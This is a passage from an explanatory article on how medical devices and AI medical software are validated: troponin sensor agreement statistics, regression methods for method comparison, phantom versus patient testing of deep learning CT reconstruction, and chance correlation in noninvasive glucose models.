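Doctors compare troponin with a threshold, usually the level that 99% of healthy people do not exceed, which the paper gives as 10 to 40 pg/mL. The patients' concentrations ranged from below 4 to about 21,000 pg/mL. Such a wide range raises r, as it did on a smaller scale in the peak flow data. The main text does not specify whether the researchers calculated r from the concentrations or from their logarithms, but either method can hide large errors near the threshold.

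On the ordinary scale, a few very high readings determine the correlation coefficient, r. Suppose eight samples contain 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 5,000 and 20,000 pg/mL, and a device shows 60 for each of the first six, then 4,800 and 20,500. The device gives the same reading for a healthy person and for one with four times the threshold level, yet r is 0.9998.

Some laboratory researchers take logarithms of the readings before calculating r, as in *Method Comparison and Clinical Performance of Breast Cancer Tumor Markers*, so that the highest readings don't dominate. But a wide range still inflates r. If concentrations are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 4 to 21,000, their base-10 logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.07. By the formula for r in the previous section, an r of 0.988 is then consistent with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.17. Multiplying that by 1.96 and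 converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 2.1, so a sample with 40 pg/mL could read anywhere from 19 to 85. The UCLA sensor may well do better than this, but r alone does not show it.

The sorting into ranges is more informative, since one boundary is at 40 pg/mL. The networks sorted all 68 troponin readings correctly, after the researchers excluded two "undetermined" ones, at 76 and 1,582 pg/mL. Even with no errors among 35 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. Readings of 5 and 35 pg/mL fall in the same range, so the sorting doesn't test a threshold of 10 or 20.

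The paper gives NT-proBNP thresholds of 125 pg/mL for chronic heart failure and 300 pg/mL for acute heart failure. Five of the 70 readings fell on the wrong side of 125. In three, the sensor showed about 300 when the ELISA measured less than 125, so the error crossed both thresholds. The sensor reported the other two as negative, although the ELISA measured 222 and 308. The researchers argue that such borderline results would lead to a repeat test and would not change treatment. That is plausible for readings near a threshold, but a doctor who sees a negative result has little reason to repeat the test.

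The correlation (r) leaves out the two NT-proBNP readings and four CK-MB readings that the networks wrongly called negative, because the networks produced no number for them.

The reference analyser, the Access 2, reported no values below 4 pg/mL, so the patient samples cannot confirm the sensor's detection limit of 0.12 pg/mL, which is based only on artificial samples.

### When the reference is wrong too

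Each reading is the true value plus an error, so the difference between two devices' readings contains both errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add. For example, if a device's errors have a standard deviation of 8 and the reference's have one of 6, the differences have a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10. Attributing all of that spread to the device overstates its error. If repeat measurements have shown that the reference's errors have a standard deviation of 6, subtracting their variance gives the device's own standard deviation, √(100 − 36) = 8.

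Han and colleagues suggest that the manual ELISA explains the sensor's poor CV for NT-proBNP, 26.1%. The ELISA's own repeat readings had a CV of 10.2%. Even if all of that variation had carried over into the sensor's CV, removing it would leave √(26.1² − 10.2²), or 24%. It probably did not carry over directly, because a CV compares repeat readings from the same device. A noisy reference could still have done some harm during training by giving the networks inaccurate targets.

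The same rule matters for troponin because doctors mainly use sensitive troponin tests to look for a change between samples taken hours apart. With a CV of 7.9%, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 7.9% × √2, or 11%, so a change of less than about 22% could be noise. In the preprint of the same paper, Han, Eryilmaz and colleagues (2025) list a CV of 5.1% to 6.2% for the Access 2, so its limit is 14% to 17%.

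The errors of the sensor and its references are not always independent, because both use antibodies and a substance in one patient's blood might disturb both in the same direction. If the errors in the example above had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences would be 64 + 36 − 2 × 0.5 × 8 × 6 = 52, and the standard deviation would be 7.2 rather than 10, making the device look better than it is.

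Training makes this problem worse. The researchers trained the troponin networks to reproduce the Access 2's results and then scored them against the Access 2. If the analyser read 20% too high, a sample containing 34 pg/mL would show 41, the networks would learn to output 41, and the comparison would show no difference. Random errors in the reference partly average out as the training data grow, but a bias remains however many samples there are. To detect it, researchers need a reference that was not used in training, such as a more exact laboratory method or samples of known concentration.

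The effect of a copied bias depends on how doctors use the reading. If they set their threshold from the analyser's readings in healthy people, a sensor with the same bias can safely use the same threshold. A constant percentage bias also cancels when a doctor compares two samples from one patient on the same device. A copied bias does harm when the threshold comes from a different method.

The networks sorted samples best where the reference was most automated, with 100% accuracy for troponin, 95.5% for CK-MB and 92.9% for NT-proBNP. The researchers took this as a sign that reference quality affects apparent accuracy. This is reasonable in principle, but three proteins are little evidence, and troponin was also the easiest to sort. Its 40 pg/mL boundary is more than 300 times the sensor's detection limit for troponin, while the NT-proBNP boundary is only 3 times its detection limit.

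### Deming and Passing-Bablok regression

Because error on the horizontal axis flattens an ordinary regression line, laboratories use methods that allow for error on both axes.

Deming regression draws the line that keeps the errors on both axes as small as possible, weighting each axis by how precise that method is. It needs λ, the variance of the device's error divided by the variance of the reference's error:

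slope = [ V − λU + √( (V − λU)² + 4λC² ) ] / (2C)

Here U is the variance of the reference readings, V the variance of the device readings and C their covariance. For errors of 8 and 6, λ is 64/36, or 1.8. In Bland and Altman's simulation, where ordinary regression wrongly suggested an error of scale, the two measurements were equally noisy, so λ is 1. The Deming slope for the same data is 0.97, close to the true value of 1. The method's weakness is that researchers have to know λ or estimate it from repeat measurements.

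Passing-Bablok regression does not need λ. It calculates the slope of the line through every pair of samples, ranks the slopes, and takes the median. It then moves up the ranked list by one place for each slope below −1, so that swapping the axes gives a consistent answer. The intercept is the median, across all samples, of the test reading minus the slope times the reference reading.

Passing-Bablok regression uses medians, so one bad reading has little effect. For example, if the reference gives 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and the device gives 12, 22, 32, 42 and 90, ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.76. Passing-Bablok gives a slope of 1, because six of the ten pairwise slopes are exactly 1, and an intercept of 2. If the confidence interval for the slope includes 1 and the one for the intercept includes 0, the data show no clear systematic difference. According to *Reliability Associated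 with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine*, the relation must be linear, and the errors of the two measurement methods must have the same distribution and a constant ratio of variances.

These lines can reveal a problem that the average difference does not show. *Limitations and opportunities of whole blood bilirubin measurements by GEM premier 4000®* compared two analysers for bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice. The bias was only −0.14 µmol/L, but the Passing-Bablok line put the GEM reading at 1.43 times the reference value minus 61. A sample at 60 µmol/L on the reference would read about 25 on the GEM, and one at 300 would read about 368. The wide limits of agreement, −82 to 81 µmol/L, also indicated a problem.

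A slope does not show which of the two analysers is inaccurate. Dufey (2024), in *Robust Regression Techniques for Multiple Method Comparison and Transformation*, reanalysed bilirubin results from seven laboratory tests on blood from newborns. Each test gave consistent results on its own, but some of the slopes between them were far from 1, which could leave babies with high bilirubin untreated. A new device could closely match one of these tests and still disagree with others.

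### Choosing a reference

Bakker and colleagues rank references for wearables and other sensor-based devices, but the logic of their ranking also applies to a blood test. The highest rank is a defining reference, a method so closely tied to the quantity that it sets the medical definition, such as laboratory light-absorption analysis of arterial blood for oxygen saturation. Principal references, which also record objectively but lack that status, rank next. Manual references, which depend on a trained professional's observation, rank below them, followed by reports from patients or relatives.

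If none of these exists, researchers can develop a new comparator before the study starts. The last resort is to use anchor measures, which are related to the quantity but use different units, so researchers can only look for an association. The framework asks for several anchors because, with only one, developers would tune their algorithm to match it and the algorithm would inherit that anchor's flaws, much as the troponin networks could inherit a bias from the Access 2.

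The framework allows a lower-ranked reference only if the higher-ranked one would expose participants to unacceptable risk or does not suit the patients or the setting. Cost and convenience are rarely good enough reasons. For blood pressure, for example, the defining reference is a catheter inside an artery, which may be too risky for volunteers, so an automatic cuff can replace it. The automatic cuff may be unsuitable for people with irregular heartbeats, and a trained observer with a manual cuff is then the better choice.

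A weakness of the UCLA study is that it did not use one automated analyser as the reference for all three proteins. The Access 2 could have served, since Han and colleagues list CK-MB and NT-proBNP among the proteins it can measure. They recommend an automated, FDA-cleared test for NT-proBNP in future studies.

### What matching a marketed device proves

A 510(k) submission often includes this kind of comparison, with a device already on sale as the reference. Close agreement is useful if doctors already know how to act on the old device's readings, even though both devices may be wrong. The same is true when makers compare glucose sensors with commercial monitors. But close agreement does not show how the new device performs outside the tested range or whether it improves diagnosis.

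Small differences can also accumulate, because each cleared device can become the predicate for the next. If four successive devices each read 5% higher than the one before, the last reads 22% higher than the original, even though each comparison looked acceptable. Multiplying the steps doesn't always give the correct total, either. In Dufey's analysis of six antibody tests for the virus that causes COVID-19, the slope between two tests was 0.54 when he compared them directly and 0.88 when he went through a third. Those tests correlated poorly, so this is an extreme case. A maker can avoid the problem by also testing the new device against the best available reference, and by using samples with concentrations clustered around the threshold.

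## AI image reconstruction tested on phantoms and on patients

A laboratory can compare the concentration from the heart marker test with another concentration, but no reference device can supply a true picture of a patient's liver to compare with a computed tomography (CT) image. Engineers therefore rely heavily on phantoms to test the software that forms CT images. Since about 2019, some of that software has used deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

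A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how much gets through. Reconstruction software turns the measurements into cross-sections, in which each pixel shows how strongly that spot absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units (HU). Water is 0 HU and air is −1,000. Because the scanner detects a limited number of X-ray photons, the pixel values vary at random, which radiologists call noise. More radiation reduces noise but slightly raises the risk of cancer later, so hospitals try to use the lowest dose that gives usable images. They usually report the dose as an index in milligray (mGy), which describes the scanner's output in a standard plastic cylinder, not what a particular patient absorbs.

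For decades most scanners used filtered back projection. The software sharpens each measured profile with a filter, called a kernel, and smears it back across the image along the direction the X-rays took. The profiles from all the angles add up to a picture. Iterative reconstruction, the next method to spread, uses statistical models to reduce noise. In deep learning reconstruction, the maker trains a network on low-dose and high-dose data to produce cleaner images from noisy measurements. If low-dose scans can look as clean as high-dose ones, hospitals might be able to cut the dose.

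### Measuring sharpness and noise

The American College of Radiology, which accredits US scanners, uses a plastic cylinder 20 cm across with four sections. One contains rods of Teflon, acrylic, polyethylene and air, which differ strongly from the plastic around them. Another contains faint rods that differ from their background by only about 6 HU. The third is uniform apart from two tiny metal beads, and the fourth has patterns of fine bars.

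In *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026) scanned this phantom at 12 doses from about 0.7 to 20 mGy on two scanners. They compared each of two deep learning methods, Canon's PIQE and GE HealthCare's TrueFidelity, with filtered back projection on the same scanner.

The researchers measured sharpness at the edges of the rods. A rod's edge is abrupt, but in the image it is blurred. Software plots the pixel values against distance from the rod's centre, takes the slope of that curve, and breaks the slope into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform. The result is the task transfer function (TTF), the share of the rod's contrast that remains at each level of detail. Researchers often report the level of detail at which half the contrast remains, and a higher level means a sharper image.

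Noise comes from the uniform section. The software cuts out square patches, subtracts the average and applies a Fourier transform again. This gives the noise power spectrum (NPS), which shows how much of the noise is fine grain and how much is coarse blotches. Meier and colleagues reduced it to two ratios:

noise magnitude ratio = √( area under the NPS, learned method / area under the NPS, filtered back projection )

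central frequency ratio = average frequency of the noise, learned method / average frequency, filtered back projection

A noise magnitude ratio of 0.5 means the learned method leaves half the noise. A central frequency ratio below 1 means the remaining noise is coarser. Coarse noise is a problem for radiologists because its blotches can be about the size of a small tumour.

### Predicting whether a faint lesion will show

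The third measure, low-contrast detectability, is closest to what a radiologist does. The simplest version is to count how many of the faint rods a person can see. Physicists also calculate a detectability index, d′, which is how far apart an observer's average scores for images with and without a lesion are, in standard deviations. A common formula combines the two measurements above:

d′² = [ ∬ |W|² TTF² ]² / ∬ |W|² TTF² NPS

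W is the Fourier transform of the lesion and depends on the lesion's shape and contrast. The integrals run over all levels of detail. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC for telling the two kinds of image apart is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With perfect sharpness, and noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, the formula shortens to

d′ = (contrast / noise) × √(number of pixels in the lesion)

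For a lesion that is 5 HU darker than its surroundings and covers 40 pixels, in an image with 20 HU of noise, d′ is 1.58 and the AUROC is 0.87. Noise is proportional to the inverse square root of the dose, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise to 40 HU, halves d′ to 0.79 and lowers the AUROC to 0.71.

If software averaged each pixel with its neighbours until the noise was back at 20 HU, the short formula would give 1.58 again. But the lesion would be no easier to find, because neighbouring pixels would share random errors and the 40 pixels would no longer be 40 separate measurements. The full formula accounts for these shared errors, because averaging shifts the remaining noise towards the coarse patterns that also make up the lesion.

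### Why the formula assumes linear processing

Phantom tests work for filtered back projection because the method is linear. An object with twice the contrast appears with twice the contrast, and the image of a noisy lesion is the sum of the lesion's image and the noise's image. A physicist can therefore measure sharpness on a Teflon rod and noise in blank plastic, and combine them to predict how a tumour will look.

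Suppose instead that a simple program replaces each pixel with the average of its surroundings whenever the two differ by less than 30 HU. This removes nearly all the noise in uniform plastic. The edge of the Teflon rod stays sharp, because the rod is about 900 HU brighter than the plastic and the program leaves the edge unchanged. The formula would predict excellent detection. But a small tumour 10 HU darker than the liver falls below the threshold, so the program averages it away.

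Neural networks can also respond differently to different content, depending partly on the images in their training data. A uniform plastic cylinder may be very easy to clean up, in which case a phantom test overstates how well the network works on patients. Phantom tests can also understate performance, because a network trained on patient images, which contain no circular Teflon rods, might handle the rods badly while doing well on livers.

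Meier and colleagues found clear signs of non-linear behaviour. Sharpness does not depend on dose with filtered back projection, but PIQE's sharpness fell as the dose fell. PIQE's noise also became coarser, even as the amount of noise dropped further below that of filtered back projection. At about 16 mGy, PIQE changed the half-contrast level on the Teflon rod by between −21% and +84%, depending on the kernel and the strength setting. Part of the gain may come from PIQE's finer grid of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, compared with 512 × 512 for filtered back projection. TrueFidelity gained 4% to 15%. It removed less noise than PIQE, but its sharpness and noise texture barely changed with dose.

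For the lung kernel, the phantom results and readers' opinions seem to conflict. Meier and colleagues mention a study of inflated pig lungs in which readers still rated small airways favourably in low-dose PIQE images. They suggest that readers may not notice the loss of sharpness seen in the phantom. Alternatively, rods in plastic may be a poor guide to how PIQE treats lung. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because neither tested whether anyone missed a diagnosis. Meier and colleagues also did no formal statistical tests, and two of the three authors have funding from both makers.

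One partial remedy is to measure sharpness separately at each dose and contrast, assuming that the software behaves almost linearly near each of those points. Report 233 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which *Hybrid phantom for lung CT* (2025) cites, describes such methods. However, even the lowest-contrast rods in the sharpness test differ from their background by about 100 HU, while small liver metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere) often differ from the liver by only a few tens. Automation has not solved the problem either. *Automated measurement of detectability index in CT imaging* (2025) describes software that calculates d′ from the accreditation phantom, but the researchers had tested it only with filtered back projection, on one scanner.

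### From phantom readers to patients with liver metastases

Another way to avoid using the formula is to ask people to look for lesions in phantom images. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* (2024) used phantoms that imitate the anatomy of the neck. Several readers found low-contrast lesions 1 cm across more reliably with deep learning than with iterative reconstruction or filtered back projection. The researchers concluded that doses as low as 0.5 mGy may be usable if doctors accept uncertainty about smaller features. All the images had the same anatomical background and came from one scanner.

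In 2022, a group in Norway published a 20-reader study of TrueFidelity on a liver phantom. Studies of this kind showed better detection of faint lesions, with greater improvement at higher strength settings. The group therefore chose the high-strength setting for a study in patients, *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions at standard-dose and reduced-dose* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025).

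Forty-four people with known liver metastases who were due for a routine scan took part. Each had a standard-dose scan and then two more scans of the upper abdomen, at about 54% and 36% of the standard radiation dose, all after a single injection of contrast agent (a fluid that makes blood vessels and organs stand out). The researchers reconstructed every scan twice, with iterative reconstruction and with TrueFidelity. Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, marked liver lesions without knowing the dose or the reconstruction method. A third radiologist decided which lesions were real, using the standard-dose scans and all of each patient's earlier and later imaging.

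The analysis covered 348 lesions of up to 20 mm, of which 297 were metastases. A lesion counted as found if at least one radiologist rated it as having an intermediate or higher probability of being a lesion.

| | Standard dose, iterative | Standard dose, deep learning | Medium dose, iterative | Medium dose, deep learning | Low dose, iterative | Low dose, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
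| Mean dose index (mGy) | 14.2 | 14.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Noise in the liver (HU) | 11.2 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio, liver against muscle | 5.6 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Found, 233 lesions up to 10 mm | 185 (79%) | 184 (79%) | 130 (56%) | 128 (55%) | 102 (44%) | 105 (45%) |
| Found, 115 lesions over 10 mm | 104 (90%) | 105 (91%) | 92 (80%) | 99 (86%) | 99 (86%) | 100 (87%) |

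A comparison of the first and last columns shows that the low-dose deep learning images had less noise and a higher contrast-to-noise ratio than the standard-dose iterative images, but the radiologists found 80 fewer small lesions on them. A hospital that relied only on the noise and contrast-to-noise figures could have concluded that it was safe to cut the dose by almost two thirds.

The noise figures also don't follow the square-root rule. Cutting the dose from 14.2 to 5.1 mGy should raise noise by about 67%, but with TrueFidelity it rose by 26%. The network smoothed the images without recovering the information lost with the missing photons. This fits Meier's phantom tests, in which TrueFidelity's noise ratio hardly changed with dose. A steady ratio only means that the software removed a similar share of the noise at each dose, while the underlying measurements still got worse as the dose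 fell.

At equal dose, the two methods found lesions about equally well. In a regression that accounted for lesion size and for patients with several lesions, the odds of finding a lesion were 1.11 times as high with deep learning (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.49), so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.

The comparison between doses has two weaknesses. The third radiologist worked from the standard-dose scans, so any real lesion visible only at low dose might have counted as a false alarm. The reduced-dose scans were also taken slightly later, when the liver was about 6 HU less bright, which could have made dark lesions harder to see. Njølstad and colleagues acknowledge the delay but think dose explains most of the loss. They are probably right, because the two reduced-dose scans, taken in varying order, differed in liver brightness by only 0.7 HU, and the radiologists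 still found fewer small lesions at the lower dose.

The drop was much smaller for larger lesions, and for those over 10 mm it was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that lower doses might be enough for follow-up of stable disease, or in other cases where small lesions matter less, if further studies confirm this.

Earlier patient studies gave mixed results. According to Njølstad and colleagues, a 2022 study by Jensen and others found that the detection rate for 65 lesions of up to 5 mm fell from 96.9% at full dose with filtered back projection to 72.3% at reduced dose with deep learning. That reduced dose was 12.2 mGy, close to the Norwegian standard dose of 14.2 mGy, so percentage cuts from different hospitals are hard to compare. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (2024) reported that, at an unchanged dose, one of two readers found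 significantly more metastases with high-strength TrueFidelity than with iterative reconstruction.

### What the FDA provides

In the United States, makers have generally brought this software to market through the 510(k) route, citing an earlier scanner or reconstruction method as the predicate. The FDA publishes a catalogue of free test methods, called regulatory science tools. One of them, LCD-CT, tests low-contrast detectability for non-linear reconstruction and denoising software.

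A developer repeatedly scans a phantom containing four faint rods. The narrowest is 3 mm wide and differs from its background by 14 HU, and the widest is 10 mm wide and differs by 3 HU. The program then applies a model observer, a mathematical stand-in for a human reader, to image patches with and without a rod, and calculates d′ and the AUROC. The program works on the finished images instead of combining a separate TTF and NPS, so the processing does not have to be linear.

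That removes one of the two problems but not the other, because the rods sit in uniform plastic at positions the program already knows. In Njølstad's study, the radiologists' false alarms included blood vessels, bile-duct branches and patches of fat, which a uniform phantom doesn't have. A reader study like the Norwegian one, run at several hospitals, would be stronger evidence for a claim about dose.

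### An ovarian phantom for ultrasound AI

Phantoms could also test software that interprets images rather than forming them. *Standardized Phantoms Challenge Unvalidated Gynecological AI* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary, describes a new modular phantom for ultrasound of ovarian masses. The phantom simulates varied tissue properties and anatomical structures, and Yesil presents it as a way to test AI models on working scanners before hospitals use the models.

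Despite the title, the commentary reports no result from any AI model on the phantom, and it does not name the phantom's developers. Its performance figures come from other sources. One of them, a 63% cut in referrals to experts, originates in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen and Epstein, 2025), which used 17,119 images from 3,652 patients and no phantom. Yesil also writes that such software performs worse when it is moved between scanners, but gives no measurements. Christiansen and Epstein's team tested for this by training a model on all but one of 20 centres, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each centre. They reported robust performance across centres and ultrasound systems.

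Researchers could still add to that evidence by scanning the same artificial mass in a phantom on ten machines, or with ten operators, to see whether the model's answer changes. This would not show how well the model recognises cancer, because a "malignant" mass in a phantom is only its builder's idea of what a malignant mass looks like.

Other researchers have trained AI on phantom images. In *Modular eFAST tissue phantom for AI-based ultrasound triage* (2025), Mejia, Hernandez Torres and colleagues describe an artificial torso they built for the US Army Institute of Surgical Research, with a moving chest and interchangeable injuries. They used its images to train models for an ultrasound examination that looks for internal bleeding and collapsed lungs. An earlier paper, *An extended focused assessment with sonography in trauma ultrasound tissue-mimicking phantom* (2023), describes a phantom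 for the same examination. The fullness of its bladder varied, but its other organ sizes and the severity of bleeding did not, and the researchers wrote that their models needed further training and validation on human or animal images.

### What phantoms do well

A phantom can reveal drift in a scanner, just as it can in a wristband's detector. *Multi‐system evaluation of baseline‐referenced gray scale CNR profile deviation* (2026) tested four ultrasound systems from three makers on a block of urethane rubber, measuring deviation from a baseline. Sound travels through the rubber at 1,450 metres a second, against about 1,540 in soft tissue, but the difference hardly matters when checking whether a machine has changed since its baseline. The researchers also switched off speckle reduction, edge enhancement and automatic image optimisation. This makes hardware faults easier to spot, but the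 results don't cover processing that doctors may leave switched on.

Phantoms also allow experiments that no ethics committee would approve in people. Meier and colleagues scanned at 12 doses, while Njølstad and colleagues scanned each patient only three times, and the timing of the contrast agent differed between those scans. Gulizia, Dromain and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of hypovascular liver lesion detectability in dual-energy CT*, fitted three rings to one abdominal phantom to imitate different body sizes. Su, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of a novel deep learning reconstruction algorithm on image quality*, filled a phantom with iodine at concentrations from 0 to 40 mg/mL and used Bland-Altman analysis to check the scanner's CT numbers, whereas the correct number for a given spot in a patient's liver is unknown.

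These strengths make phantoms useful for choosing which settings to try in patients and for rejecting some early. If a method blurs a high-contrast rod at low dose, a hospital has reason to be careful with it. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the builder of a phantom decides how many lesions it has, what they look like and what surrounds them. A good result therefore cannot show how many metastases a radiologist will miss at half the dose.

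## A glucose phantom that contained no glucose

The CT phantoms contained rods and artificial lesions for the software to show, but a phantom can also test a device by leaving out the substance it should measure. If the device still seems to work, something else must explain the result. In *Phantom Glucose Calibration Models from Simulated Noninvasive Human Near-Infrared Spectra*, Arnold, Burmeister and Small (1998) ran this test on attempts to measure blood glucose by shining light through the body.

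Near-infrared light, just beyond visible red, passes through several millimetres of tissue. Glucose absorbs some of its wavelengths more than others, so the spectrum (the amount absorbed at each wavelength) should change with glucose concentration. But the change is tiny, and water absorbs far more light than glucose does, by an amount that shifts with temperature. Researchers therefore record many spectra from a volunteer whose glucose is changing, take blood readings over the same period, and fit a statistical model that links the two. By 1998, researchers had published several reports presenting small prediction errors from such sessions as proof that the method worked.

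### The 1998 experiment

The same laboratory had worked out how to imitate human spectra by stacking layers of water, fat and muscle, as Burmeister, Chung and Arnold (1998) describe in *Phantoms for Noninvasive Blood Glucose Sensing with Near Infrared Transmission Spectroscopy*. Water and fat were enough between about 1,500 and 1,850 nanometres, but the phantom also needed muscle between 2,000 and 2,500 nanometres. Animal fat and muscle had essentially the same spectra as human tissue. To match webbing tissue 6.7 mm thick, they combined 5.0 to 6.4 mm of water with 1.4 to 4.2 mm of fat.

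For the glucose experiment, Arnold and colleagues recorded a series of simulated human spectra from samples without glucose. They then assigned a glucose value to each spectrum and fitted models by partial least squares (PLS), the usual method in this field. PLS works as follows:

1. Subtract the average spectrum from every spectrum, and the average glucose value from every glucose value.
2. For each wavelength, calculate how strongly absorption and glucose rise and fall together (their covariance). These covariances, scaled to a standard length, become the weights.
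3. Multiply each spectrum by the weights and add up the results. This gives one score per sample, and the set of scores is called a factor. Fit a straight line from the scores to glucose.
4. Remove what the factor explains and repeat the procedure on the remainder. Stop when further factors no longer improve predictions for samples left out of the fit.

In symbols, with the spectra as the rows of a matrix X and the glucose values in a column y, the first factor is

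w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖,  t = Xw

where w holds the weights and t the scores. Neither formula includes the spectrum of glucose itself, so any feature that changes in step with the glucose values receives weight.

When Arnold and colleagues assigned the values at random, the models could not predict them. When the values depended on the order of the spectra in time, the models appeared to work, with errors essentially identical to those other groups had published as evidence of success in people. Arnold's group attributed the result to a chance correlation over time between the assigned values and some uncontrolled condition in the experiment.

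Samples without any glucose produced the same small errors as the earlier studies, so those errors were not evidence that the studies had measured glucose, though this does not prove that they measured none.

### A lamp that works as a clock

Suppose a spectrometer's sensor cannot detect glucose, and its lamp slowly dims over the 90 minutes after a volunteer has a sugary drink. A researcher fits a straight line to predict glucose from brightness, using the readings at 0, 30, 60 and 90 minutes, and tests it on the other three readings.

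| Minutes after the drink | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp brightness (% of start) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Blood glucose (mg/dL) | 90 | 108 | 122 | 140 | 149 | 166 | 177 |
| Used for | fitting | test | fitting | test | fitting | test | fitting |
| Glucose predicted from brightness | 91 | 106 | 120 | 135 | 149 | 163 | 178 |

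The fitted line is glucose = 91.3 + 144 × (percentage points of brightness lost). On the test readings, its average error is 3.5 mg/dL, which would be excellent for a glucose meter. Three hours after the drink, the volunteer's glucose is back at 90, but the lamp has dimmed to 98.8% of its original brightness and the device shows 264.

Wong, at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, found that near-infrared glucose readings taken two months apart under the same conditions could differ by up to 200% because of time and machine drift. The body also changes during a session. Heise, Delbeck and Marbach (2021), in *Noninvasive Monitoring of Glucose Using Near-Infrared Reflection Spectroscopy of Skin*, recorded spectra from the inner lip and held the contact area at 37°C, but water and its response to temperature were still the main sources of variation.

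### Why flexible models are more exposed

A straight-line fit of glucose to brightness would fail over the full three hours, because the lamp keeps dimming while glucose rises and then falls. But a neural network can fit almost any curve, so one trained on a reading every half hour could link a brightness of 99.4% to 177 mg/dL and 98.8% to 90, and fill in the values between. The lamp's brightness would indicate how much time had passed, and the network would store the volunteer's glucose at each time. This is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the answer in its data.

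PLS is less flexible because it predicts from a weighted sum of the readings at each wavelength, but it can still fit drift. If the lamp dims steadily while the room warms and then cools, a PLS model with ten factors can combine the two trends into a curve that rises and falls.

Models with many inputs also fit noise. If a linear model uses p columns of random numbers to fit n readings, it explains on average a share p/(n − 1) of their variation. With 10 columns and 49 readings, that is 21%. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2012), in *Study of Chance Correlation in Blood Glucose Sensing*, investigated this by using random numbers as both spectra and glucose values. Testing on held-out readings reveals this kind of fit because random noise does not repeat. It may not reveal drift, because a held-out reading at 45 minutes shares most of its drift with the training readings at 30 and 60.

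In *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation*, Ramesh, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published models that estimate glucose from a pulse wave, the kind of signal the wristband records. They trained and tested the models on short windows of recordings from surgical patients, and several windows shared one laboratory glucose value. When they split the data more strictly, a flexible model's score dropped by a large amount.

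When windows from one recording could appear in both training and test data, a deep network reached an R² of 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Its R² fell to −0.08 on a separate session from patients it had trained on, and was −0.04 on new patients. A PLS model scored about 0 in all three tests. The deep network had probably learned to recognise recordings rather than drift, but the remedy is the same. The comparison doesn't cleanly show the effect of model flexibility, because a second neural network scored 0 even when training and test data could share recordings, and the data were prepared differently for different models.

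### Checks for chance correlation

The easiest check is to shuffle the glucose values among the spectra and fit the model again. If it still predicts well, the analysis is leaking answers from the test data into training. This check cannot distinguish a model that tracks glucose from one that tracks drift, because shuffling destroys the spectra's link to either. The glucose-free phantoms passed it because their models failed when the assigned glucose values were random and worked when they were time-ordered, as a real glucose sensor would.

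A harder version is to assign the spectra a smooth, made-up glucose curve that has no correlation with the real one. A model that measures glucose should fail to predict this curve, but a flexible model that tracks elapsed time may predict it well. *Workshop on Noninvasive Glucose Monitoring 2024* (Kang, Arnold and Steenkamp, 2025) summarises an October 2024 workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Arnold gave similar advice. He recommended challenging machine-learning models with new ways of assigning the data, to find out whether they respond to glucose itself. He also discussed how the choice of data split affects how robust a model appears.

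Researchers can also repeat the 1998 experiment alongside a human study. They measure a glucose-free phantom at the same times as the volunteer and assign it the volunteer's glucose values. If the model can predict those values from the phantom measurements, its predictions are based on changes in the instrument or the room. This check misses changes in the volunteer, such as warmer skin or increased blood flow after a drink. To test for those, researchers need another session in which the volunteer has a sugar-free drink. A working device should show nearly constant glucose during that session.

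Making glucose rise and fall several times in a session weakens the correlation with a steady drift. If glucose follows a sine wave with k complete cycles, its correlation with a straight-line drift is at most

√24 / (2πk) = 0.78 / k

which is 0.78 for one cycle and 0.19 for four. A flexible model could still learn all four cycles if the test readings lie between the training readings.

Test readings should therefore come from different days than the training readings. For data recorded over time, *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for machine learning in science, cites research supporting blocked splits, which hold out whole stretches of time instead of scattered readings. But if the lamp warms up the same way every morning and every volunteer drinks at nine o'clock, the model can still pass the test by tracking the lamp's drift instead of glucose. Varying the time of the drink keeps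 glucose from rising in step with that drift.

### Does the model use glucose's own spectrum?

Another check is whether the weights that PLS gives to the wavelengths resemble the spectrum of glucose, as they should after allowing for the background. *Accurate Post-Calibration Predictions for Noninvasive Glucose Measurements in People* describes 160 PLS models, each fitted to a different person's data from Raman spectroscopy, which measures small shifts in the wavelength of scattered laser light that depend on the molecules it hits. The weights were consistent from person to person, and the researchers compared their average with the Raman spectrum of a glucose solution. They concluded that the link with glucose was not spurious. Consistency alone would be weak evidence, because measurements made with the same kind of instrument and protocol could share an artefact. Resemblance to the glucose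 spectrum is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to occur by accident.

Heise and colleagues avoided fitting to blood readings in the first place. They calculated the weights b from two ingredients:

b = Σ⁻¹g / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

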